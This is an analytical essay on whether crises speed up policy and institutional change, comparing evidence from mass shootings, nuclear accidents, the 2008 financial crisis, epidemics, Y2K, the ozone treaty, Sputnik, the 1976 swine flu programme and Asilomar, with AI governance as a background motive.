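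Gun policy is an extreme case, because the two sides were far apart before the shootings. Chen and Kappelman tested whether legislators voted differently after a mass shooting in their district. They used votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive. They then compared 90 legislators whose districts had suffered one of 53 mass shootings with legislators whose districts had suffered none. In the latest version of their paper, from March 2026, the estimated effect is close to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.21 standard deviations. Neither school shootings nor shootings with more deaths had a detectable effect.

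Chen and Kappelman's analysis of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting shows how an anecdote can mislead. Connecticut's Republican Senate leader, who represented the town, helped pass a strict gun law afterwards and moved sharply towards restriction on their scale. But shifts that large were just as common among legislators who had seen no shooting. Most of the shift also appears in the score for 2012, even though the shooting happened on 14 December of that year.

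Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators whose districts had had a mass shooting. One Republican told them that party leaders had threatened to withdraw a million dollars in campaign support for every tweet about gun control. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm this. If such threats are common, they would explain how a legislator could be moved by a shooting but still vote as before.

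The design compares legislators near a shooting with legislators elsewhere, so its estimate would be zero even if a shooting had changed votes equally across the country. Chen and Kappelman widened the affected area to 100 miles and again found no effect, but news of Sandy Hook reached legislators nationwide. A legislature can also change its laws without any member changing position, if its leaders bring different bills to a vote. That may be why Luca and colleagues found that state policy followed the party in control, while Chen and Kappelman found no change in legislators' positions.

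### Measuring change and measuring speed

When people now apply the crisis hypothesis to governments, they are largely making a claim about speed, but none of these researchers measured how long a decision took from the day of a shock.

| Study | Shock | Outcome | How finely it measures time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly and Drazen | Extreme values of five economic indicators | The same indicator later on | Compares one period with a later one |
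| Fidrmuc and Tichit | Fall in output since 1989 | Market reform scores | Yearly |
| Gokmen and colleagues | Financial crises | Liberalisation scores | Yearly, with a main estimate averaged over five years |
| Mian and colleagues | Financial crises | Polarisation and financial reform | Five years before against five years after |
| Nohrstedt and colleagues, countries | Natural disasters | Governments' scores for their own policies | Two periods of about four years |
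| Nohrstedt and colleagues, cities | Natural disasters | Number of measures reported | No adoption dates |
| Chen and Kappelman | Mass shootings | Votes on gun bills | Yearly |

Long reporting periods can hide a fast response. In the Hyogo comparison, suppose floods strike two countries early in 2008, when each deserves a score of 3, and each then adopts reforms worth one point. The first country acts within three months and reports a 4 in every round. The second takes until 2012, so it reports a 3 in the first period and a 4 in the second. The measured change is zero for the first country and one point for the second. If hard-hit governments often acted at once, this could even produce the slightly negative relationship that Nohrstedt and colleagues found, but whether they did can't be determined from the study's data.

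An average over several years also mixes the size of a reform with its delay. If a government adopts a reform of size S after d years, the average over the five years following the crisis rises by

S × (5 − d)/5.

A reform worth 0.1 that takes effect immediately raises the five-year average by 0.1, as does a reform worth 0.5 that takes effect after four years. Emergency measures that a government withdraws within months barely change the average.

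Fidrmuc and Tichit came closest to measuring speed, because they used the change from one year to the next. But a yearly score cannot distinguish a law passed in three weeks from one passed in eleven months. In the city data, cities took more measures after recent disasters than after older ones. This fits the idea that a policy window closes as interest fades, although the study did not count anything a city did in the same year as the disaster.

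A direct test would track pending proposals and record the month each one passed, if it did. It would estimate the chance that a proposal still pending at the start of a month is adopted during that month. If shocks speed up decisions, that chance should jump in the months after a shock and then fall back. The test would have to include proposals that never passed, which are much harder to list than laws.

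Findings about the amount of change can rule out fast, lasting change, but they can't show that it happened. If a policy is the same five years after a shock, no lasting change happened quickly. If it is very different, the change may have come at any time from the first week to the fifth year.

### Which versions of the claim survive

The evidence weighs against the idea that a shock is enough to bring fast action. Hundreds of financial crises, many natural disasters and 53 mass shootings usually led to little or no lasting change of the kind reformers wanted. The evidence also weighs against the broad claim that institutions change only after a crisis, since most countries in the Hyogo data reported progress and those with quieter years tended to report more. Studies that do not record speed cannot show whether an institution can reach crisis speed without a shock.

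The evidence supports the claim that a shock improves the odds of reform only for extreme inflation, distorted exchange rates and the collapse of planned economies. For other crises the average effect is near zero, but an average can hide a real change in the odds of a rare outcome. If a disaster raised the chance of a major reform, worth one point on the Hyogo scale, from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the average score of the affected countries would rise by only 0.04. With 85 countries split into two equal groups, and a typical spread between countries of 0.45 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 0.2, which is too large to detect such an effect. Chen and Kappelman's result similarly leaves open the possibility that a few legislators changed their position while most did not.

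The last version, in which institutions need an agreed goal as well as a shock, fits the pattern best. Anyone can check inflation and the black-market premium, and their cures are well known. Most of the post-communist governments were moving towards the same kind of economy. American legislators, by contrast, disagree about whether more gun laws or fewer would make a state safer. But none of the researchers measured agreement before the crisis and then predicted the response. Rodrik's complaint about severity therefore applies here too, since one can always say that a crisis without reform must have lacked agreement.

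The Hyogo results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a crisis speeds up institutions that already have an agreed goal. Governments had a common list of 22 activities before the disasters of 2007–2011 struck, yet the disasters made no difference to their progress. However, the list may not qualify as an agreed goal, because each government scored its own work on a five-point scale and no outsider could check whether a higher score reflected real progress.

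## Why did some disasters bring rapid action and others not?

Individual disasters have dates, so it is possible to measure the time between a shock and a decision, which the statistical studies left out. Comparing similar events also rules out some rival explanations. Three reactor accidents share many features, and two laws that followed the same financial crisis share even more.

### Three reactor accidents

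On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes of their own accord. The Option Space, an online publication on the international politics of AI, describes the response. A presidential commission's findings led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, to reform operator training and emergency planning. About nine months after the accident, the industry founded and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It evaluated plants in detail and shared the results among its members, which put weak operators under pressure from their peers.

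After the Three Mile Island accident, other governments mostly sent observers and reviewed their own rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear body, reviewed its voluntary safety standards, but no treaty followed. Governments already knew that something was missing from the international framework, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In the mid-1960s the IAEA had worked on an agreement to help countries after a nuclear accident, but had given it up as unattainable. After Three Mile Island, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked for a convention on such help. IAEA members saw the benefits but expected negotiations to take a long time, so they decided to write advisory guidelines first, which the agency issued in 1984 and 1985. This history conflicts with The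 Option Space, which explains the lack of a treaty by saying that the accident exposed American failures and "pointed to no missing international framework".

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread as far as Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation and Sweden had pressed for an explanation. The IAEA's board then called for two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, finishing by mid-August, according to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*. IAEA members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The treaty requiring countries to give notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders came into force a month later. The other, which sets out how countries are to help each other after an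 accident, came into force in February 1987.

The IAEA clearly mattered. It had both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade Moscow to attend a conference called by its rivals. According to The Option Space, the work would probably have taken years without the agency. But the IAEA had also existed in 1979, and two other things had changed by 1986. Governments had treated reactor safety as a national matter because a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country, and that view was hard to defend after fallout from Chernobyl landed on other countries. The guidelines had also appeared since 1979, which gave the drafters something to work from. Comparing the two accidents cannot show which change mattered more.

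The accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. IAEA members endorsed an action plan that September, about as quickly as they had acted in 1986, but the plan was not binding. According to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*, governments also strengthened the existing conventions, partly through closer peer review. This looks like a weaker response to an equally severe accident, but it may also reflect the lack of an obvious legal gap for negotiators to fill, because by 2011 there were already treaties on notification, assistance, plant safety and radioactive waste.

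### One financial crisis, several speeds

The two American laws that followed Lehman's failure allow a closer comparison because the same shock prompted both. The size of the shock therefore cannot explain why one took 18 days and the other 22 months.

In the autumn of 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had most of the powers they needed. Chatham House describes how they coordinated emergency lending, bank guarantees and bailouts, with the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury using extraordinary powers. Congress still had to approve the money for the American rescue, and share prices fell while it hesitated. When Congress later worked on the Dodd-Frank Act, there was no comparable fall on days when it failed to pass a clause.

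International rules took longer still. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from many countries set common standards, published its Basel III rules on bank capital in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman failed, and gave banks years to comply. Governments adapted existing institutions more quickly, making the G20 their main forum for economic policy and replacing the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board.

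Chatham House lists "clear causation" among the reasons for the rapid response, since officials understood how trouble at one bank spread to others. Members of Congress disagreed about what had caused the crisis, but everyone could see that banks were unable to borrow, and knowing that was enough to stop the collapse. To prevent another one, legislators had to agree on why the banks had become so fragile.

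### Three epidemics and an unfinished treaty

SARS, a respiratory disease, spread internationally in 2003, and unusually close cooperation between countries contained it within four months. Two years later, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). The Option Space counts this as a change within an existing framework rather than a new treaty, but the regulations are legally binding, so SARS did produce international law, at a moderate pace.

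The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to less action. Critics blamed WHO for declaring an international emergency very late, and experts called for better coordination, but no new binding agreement followed.

COVID-19 was far deadlier than either. Chatham House cites more than 7 million deaths in official data and estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty until 23 months later, in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading. Their negotiators held 13 formal rounds and settled a text on 16 April 2025, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted it on 20 May, 41 months after the decision to negotiate. That is very slow compared with the five months after Chernobyl, but not especially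 slow for a treaty, since governments needed nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

The agreement is not in force either. According to WHO, countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will take effect 30 days after 60 countries ratify it. Under the planned annex, countries that find a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

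Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries want the countries that supply samples and data to keep control of them, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different routes of access. Both sides accept binding contracts but disagree about when the obligations should begin and whom they should cover. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that blanket terms might slow research and drive companies to obtain what they need elsewhere.

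The argument continued this autumn. A September round ended without consensus, and a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the campaign group Third World Network). When talks resumed on 2 November, Algeria, speaking for African countries, objected to "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A few weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly had called on negotiators to conclude. On 13 November, they reaffirmed that they would have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). If they succeed, countries will start signing more than seven years after WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency.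 On present policy, the United States will not be among them. Its health secretary told the 2025 Assembly "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025, *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics*).

The Option Space suggests that the dispute over where the virus came from made cooperation harder than after Chernobyl, where the radiation clearly came from a Soviet reactor. The dispute may have soured relations between Washington and Beijing, but it does not explain the deadlock over the annex, where delegations are arguing about who controls samples and who gets vaccines.

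### Relief comes before prevention

Across these cases, governments did not act faster after deadlier events. Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time but changed the American nuclear industry within a year, while COVID-19 killed millions and led to a treaty that is not yet open for signature. Speed depended more clearly on whether a measure was meant to relieve harm from the present event, set rules for responding to the next one, or make the next one less likely.

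| Shock | Action | Purpose | Time from the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | US industry sets up its inspection body | Prevention | About 9 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | IAEA guidelines on assistance and notification | Response | 5 to 6 years |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions adopted | Response | 5 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety adopted | Prevention | 8 years |
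| Fukushima, March 2011 | IAEA action plan (not binding) | Prevention and response | 6 months |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Bank rescue law | Relief | 18 days |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | Prevention | 22 months |
| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Basel III rules published | Prevention | 27 months |
| SARS, 2003 | Outbreak contained | Relief | 4 months |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations | Response | About 2 years |
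| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement adopted | Prevention and response | 5 years 4 months |

The finance and epidemic cases fit the claim that a shock speeds up relief more than prevention. Even in the pandemic, the quick successes were scientific, especially the vaccines.

In the five months after Chernobyl, governments wrote two binding treaties on future nuclear accidents. The treaties tell countries to warn and help one another after an accident, but neither makes a reactor less likely to explode. Countries did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and one on spent fuel and radioactive waste followed in 1997. The response to Chernobyl therefore refutes the idea that shocks speed up only emergency aid, but it supports the narrower idea that prevention comes last.

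The order of events in 1986 suggests that action can come faster when governments do not first have to agree on what caused a disaster. The Soviet Union did not give a full account of the Chernobyl accident until 25 August, after the experts had finished their drafts. Governments could agree that a country should warn its neighbours of an accident without knowing why the reactor exploded. A convention on reactor safety, by contrast, has to address what makes reactors unsafe, and it tells governments how to run an industry at home. Similarly, Congress was able to rescue banks in 2008 while still arguing about what had gone wrong with them.

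The war of attrition model also predicts that a deadlock lasts longer when delay hurts less. Delay hurts most during the emergency, when governments decide on relief. By the time they turn to prevention, markets have steadied or infections have fallen, but the new rules would still impose costs on banks, reactor operators or drug companies, which can organise against them.

Part of the pattern, however, comes from the meaning of the words. Relief that arrives two years late is no longer relief, so slow relief tends to go unrecorded or to appear as a failure to act. Preventive measures are also usually harder to write. To judge whether a shock sped up a measure, we need to know how long that kind of measure would otherwise take. The Option Space mentions that governments took 14 months to agree the treaty banning landmines, and calls this fast-track diplomacy. By comparison, five months for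 the Chernobyl conventions is remarkably fast. Eight years for a convention on nuclear safety looks like ordinary diplomatic speed, and it is hard to tell whether the explosion hurried it at all.

Three Mile Island fits the pattern worst. The accident caused little harm to relieve, and the companies, at least, acted quickly to prevent another. They did not need a legislature or a foreign government to agree, and each had a direct interest in the others' safety because one operator's accident had turned much of the public against the whole industry. After Chernobyl, operators set up a worldwide body modeled on the one these companies had founded. Prevention can be quick when those who have to pay for it also expect to suffer from the next accident.

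### Two lists of conditions

The Option Space and Chatham House have each tried to identify what generally separates disasters that led to action from those that did not. Both were looking for lessons for AI, and neither relied only on success stories.

The Option Space names five conditions for a disaster to lead to an international agreement. A body with the expertise and standing to convene governments must already exist. The cause of the harm must be clear, and the harm must cross borders. The main governments' interests must align, and a technical or legal solution must be ready to use.

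Chatham House names four factors that make governance more likely to follow a crisis. People must frame the event as a shared threat instead of an isolated failure. Someone must have the authority to bypass the usual veto points, and others must accept that authority. Decisions must have established pathways to take effect, such as legal powers, international forums or emergency procedures. Enough of the important parties must have an incentive to keep the reform after the emergency ends.

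Pathways are close to The Option Space's condition of an existing body, and incentives are close to aligned politics, so the two lists together contain about seven separate conditions. Neither list includes a condition about how bad the event was.

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and a researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but there was very little international follow-up, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

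The table scores nine responses. The Three Mile Island row concerns the treaty that governments put off, not the American reforms. A result counts as fast if governments adopted a binding rule within a year. The scores are rough judgements, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Response | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Shared framing | Accepted authority | Fast binding rule |
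|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | **No** |
| Chernobyl conventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? | ? | ? | ? | **No** |
| Bank rescue law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | **No** |
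| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Ebola | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | **No** |
| WannaCry | No | Partly | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly | No | **No** |
| Pandemic Agreement | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | **No** |

### More explanations than cases

The conditions seem to matter, since the two fast responses were also the two that met nearly all of them. But the table cannot show which conditions made those responses fast. An institution existed in eight of the nine cases, including six of the seven that brought no fast rule. An institution may well be necessary, but having one was not enough.

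A ready solution separates the fast cases from the slow ones better, with WannaCry as the only slow case that scores a full yes. To account for WannaCry, the rule could also require an existing institution, a clear cause, shared framing or accepted authority. Each of these four versions fits all the scored cases, and the question marks for Fukushima could turn out to suit any of them. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and there are only nine cases. The Option Space warns that its conditions "overlap messily" and offers them as a rough map, not a way to predict events.

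More cases would help only if people scored them without knowing the outcomes. Knowing the outcome affects the "aligned politics" score most. The evidence that governments' interests were aligned in 1986 includes the fact that they signed the conventions, and the evidence that they are not aligned now includes the unfinished pandemic annex. Used that way, the condition restates the outcome, much as severity did in Rodrik's complaint about the crisis hypothesis. The ready-solution column has a milder form of the problem, because a proposal that governments adopted quickly will look as though it had been ready.

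Another plausible explanation, which neither list states separately, is how much the parties must give up to accept a measure. The Chernobyl conventions asked governments to pass on information and to tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could offer. The pandemic annex may require companies to hand over vaccines and money, and countries to give up some control over their data. WHO, like the IAEA, is an established body with experts and a procedure for making treaties, and the harm from COVID-19 crossed more borders than the fallout did. In the terms of the attrition game, V, the extra loss to whoever gives in first, was small in 1986 and is large now. The monthly loss from delay has also fallen since the pandemic ebbed, which would explain why some delegates see no reason to hurry. However, it is hard to tell from outside whether governments agreed because a measure required little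 of them or because their interests aligned, since their interests nearly always align on such measures.

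## Has fast action come without a disaster?

Nearly every case so far began with something going badly wrong. The strictest version of the crisis hypothesis, that fast action requires a disaster, can be tested against major changes that people made quickly when little or nothing had gone wrong yet. The best candidates are the repair of the world's computers before the year 2000, the ozone treaty, the founding of NASA, two occasions when people gave up a dangerous technique or weapon before it had hurt anyone, and an American vaccination programme against an epidemic that never came. An acute shock can occur without causing harm, so a case can refute the claim that speed requires a disaster and still fit the claim that it requires a shock.

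### A date that nobody could move

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1966 became 66. Such software would read 2000 as 1900, and might then reject a valid credit card, miscalculate someone's age or stop working. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first warning in 1971, according to Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, but concern spread only a few years before 2000. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager asked audiences of computer professionals who was working on the problem. According to Slate, he considered it a good result if one in ten raised a hand.

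No single event changed people's minds about Y2K. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, describes many small failures in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017). In 1992 a 104-year-old American was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had read the birth year "88" as 1988. Engineers could also test for failures by setting a clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

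Technical staff recognised the problem well before the people who controlled their budgets did. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70 per cent of IT managers were fully aware of it, but only 15 per cent of senior managers were, and 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve accounts without assurances about essential systems. Visa prepared to charge banks every month until they could process cards that expired in 2000. In the terms of the attrition game, auditors and Visa raised the monthly cost of waiting while the harm was still years away.

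The US government also started slowly. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, dates the first congressional hearing to April 1996. President Bill Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with the goal that no system critical to the government's work should suffer disruption. Officials could track progress towards this goal because the White House budget office had required quarterly reports from the large agencies since May 1997. A House subcommittee also graded the agencies on report cards, which the Department of Energy credited with getting senior managers' attention. The share of critical systems that were ready rose from 21 per cent in May 1997 to 99.9 per cent in December 1999. These figures relied on the agencies' own reports, but most of the errors that occurred after the new year were minor.

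John Koskinen, who chaired the council, describes its methods in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. He let each agency choose its representative, provided that person could make decisions on the spot. The council identified 25 sectors outside the federal government whose failure would hurt the country and asked their trade associations to help coordinate repairs. Companies were afraid to exchange information because cooperating with competitors might break antitrust law and giving bad advice might lead to a lawsuit. Congress limited that liability without the usual hearings and floor debate, although trial lawyers disliked such laws. Clinton signed the bill in October 1998, eight months after creating the council.

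Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The total is a Commerce Department estimate for 1995 to 2001, or $365 per citizen (Government Executive, *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion*, 1999). Nobody knows the worldwide figure. Koskinen put it at $200 billion (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 2000), and others have put it as high as $500 billion.

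This is strong evidence against the idea that governments and companies spend heavily on prevention only after a disaster, but weaker evidence that they can act fast without one. The council had 23 months and the whole American effort took about five years, so only parts of it, such as the liability law, happened at close to crisis speed. Still, the Senate committee noted that computer projects typically run late and over budget, so finishing on time was unusual. The date helped because it was the same for everyone and no minister or lobbyist could postpone it. The problem also required little bargaining. Most organisations had to repair their own systems and would suffer if they didn't, so nobody could gain by waiting for a rival to pay.

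### Were the repairs necessary?

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points out that Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither suffered serious trouble. Many small American firms also seem to have waited for things to break and then fixed them. Quiggin argues that large organisations could have done the same for all but a few critical systems. They didn't because a manager who advised waiting would gain little if he was right and would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if he was wrong, while nobody could blame a manager who recommended repairs.

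Quiggin also used a forecast by Gartner, a consultancy, that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999. Since no critical system failures were reported that year, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also none. But many organisations had already repaired their most important systems by 1999, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence of how unrepaired systems would have performed.

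The comparison with Italy has a similar problem. Thomas cites figures for spending in 1999 that come to $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how computerised each country was. By this measure, Italy spent about half as much as the United States, which is still a substantial amount. Countries that began late also benefited from other people's work, because automated tools had cut the price of repairs from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies.

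Some of the faults were serious. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. After 1 January 2000, faulty software in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. But forecasts of how many chips inside machinery would fail were far too high. Forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2 to 3 per cent, and testing later in 1999 put it at 0.001 per cent.

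The critical repairs were probably necessary, but some of the other work was not. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research firm IDC blamed hype for $70 billion of waste worldwide, about 22 per cent of IDC's $320 billion estimate of total spending. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who advised on the preparations, puts the waste at 10 to 20 per cent in Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?*. Both figures are informed guesses. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) notes that researchers did surprisingly little analysis afterwards, doubtless because so many people had come to call the problem a hoax.

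Y2K's reputation hides a success that counts against the crisis hypothesis. *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) treats Y2K as a rare case of companies and governments acting against a danger before science had settled how large it was, although the same bodies routinely opposed such caution on global warming. Davison told Slate that people who avert a problem "don't have the evidence" that they succeeded.

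### The ozone treaty, with and without the hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFC production, on 16 September 1987. That was 13 years after the hypothesis, 28 months after the report of the hole and nine months after formal talks on the protocol began.

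The Option Space treats the ozone hole as a warning shot. The chemical industry had successfully resisted regulation for ten years, and the discovery gave the public and politicians a reason to hurry. The warning worked only because other conditions were already in place. The UN Environment Programme had a forum for the talks, and the chemical company DuPont came to support regulation because it had alternatives to sell. The Reagan administration, which generally opposed regulation, pushed for a strong treaty after the scientific evidence convinced Secretary of State George Shultz.

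Other facts suggest the hole mattered less. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the later protocol, two months before the hole became public. During the talks, scientists still disagreed about its cause, and their models had not predicted it. Negotiators therefore based their case on the models' forecast of slow worldwide ozone loss. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later maintained that the hole had not driven the agreement. Aircraft measurements firmly linked the hole to chlorine only after the signing. In 1990 governments replaced the original target, a cut of about half, with a complete phase-out.

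The two accounts are compatible. A delegate can leave the ozone hole out of every argument while the minister at home pays attention because of it. The earlier measures were also modest. The Vienna Convention required no cuts, and every binding international limit came after the ozone hole was discovered. So the case refutes the claim that fast action needs a disaster, since nobody in 1987 could identify a victim, but not the claim that it needs a shock.

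The treaty is also an exception to the pattern in which prevention comes last, and costs help explain why. Substitutes reduced what producers lost by accepting it, and its restrictions on CFC trade with countries that stayed outside made holding out more expensive.

### Two shocks that did little harm

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch hurt nobody, and specialists had reason to expect it, since both superpowers had announced satellite plans in 1955. But the American public was astonished that the Soviet Union had launched one first, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In December an American rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras.

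President Dwight Eisenhower thought the alarm over Sputnik was exaggerated, but he sent Congress a bill for a civilian space agency on 2 April 1958 and signed it on 29 July, just under ten months after the satellite's launch. NASA opened on 1 October. It could begin so quickly partly because it took over an aeronautics agency that had existed since 1915 and had about 8,000 staff and its own laboratories. The goal of landing on the Moon came only in 1961. Sputnik shows that an event can speed up a government without harming anyone, but it was still an acute shock, so the case supports the claim that shocks produce speed.

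In 1976 the American government moved even faster, and it was wrong. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died on 4 February of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists then linked to the 1918 pandemic. About a dozen others fell ill. Manufacturers needed months to grow a vaccine in eggs, so officials believed they had to decide in March to have doses by autumn. President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would offer the vaccine to every American. He signed a law to pay for it on 15 April, ten weeks after the soldier's death.

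The programme then stalled because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against claims for injuries. That summer a mysterious pneumonia, now called Legionnaires' disease, killed about 30 people connected with a veterans' convention in Philadelphia, and many feared that it was swine flu. Tests soon ruled that out, but within about a week Congress had voted to take on the liability. Vaccinations began on 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the virus had never spread beyond Fort Dix. Officials then suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, in roughly one recipient in 100,000.

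The 1976 swine flu vaccination program is the clearest case of crisis speed without a disaster. The outbreak was an acute but small shock, and the goal was a countable number of doses. Officials took the outbreak seriously because it reminded them of the 1918 pandemic, and they acted on that comparison before they knew whether the virus could spread. They could have made the vaccine and stored it until there were more cases, as Albert Sabin, the vaccine scientist who had appeared with President Ford at the announcement, later argued. That would have let them start production immediately and decide later whether to vaccinate people.

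### Giving something up in advance

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread, and they discussed the danger at a conference in June 1973. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

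No accident had prompted the pause, so it is good evidence that people can restrain themselves before harm occurs. It spread quickly because a fairly small number of laboratories had to give up only some experiments for a few months, they knew one another's work, and many depended on the same funder. The official rules came almost two years after the letter, which is an ordinary pace for an agency. The institutes later relaxed them as evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than feared.

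Governments also banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem of lasers designed to blind soldiers. The Red Cross then convened experts, and in October 1995 states adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States had resisted such a rule until shortly before then. The process took nine years, no faster than many treaties that followed disasters. The protocol is also narrow, since armies may still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distance, even if they incidentally blind someone. It shows that states can adopt binding international rules before there are victims, but not that they can do so quickly.

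### How early did anyone act?

The cases above show that people can act before harm, but most of them acted when the danger was fairly close and experts already took it seriously. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where people tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead. These people also had to lack wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems, and feedback, meaning a chance to find out whether a measure was working before the danger arrived. The group suspected that efforts to make AI safe lack all three.

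One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, giving the most weight to how early people had acted and how little feedback they had. None was a clear example. The highest score, 7.11, went to Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Y2K scored 5.76, partly because people could fix it even if they started late. Asilomar, which AI Impacts had studied before and used for comparison, scored 5.70.

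The benchmark was the physicist Leó Szilárd, with a score of 7.24. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes how he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, when few other scientists took the idea seriously, and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936. By 1940 he had helped convince many physicists and journal editors to withhold findings that might help Germany build a bomb. He did this largely by persuading colleagues one at a time, which is very different from persuading a legislature to act.

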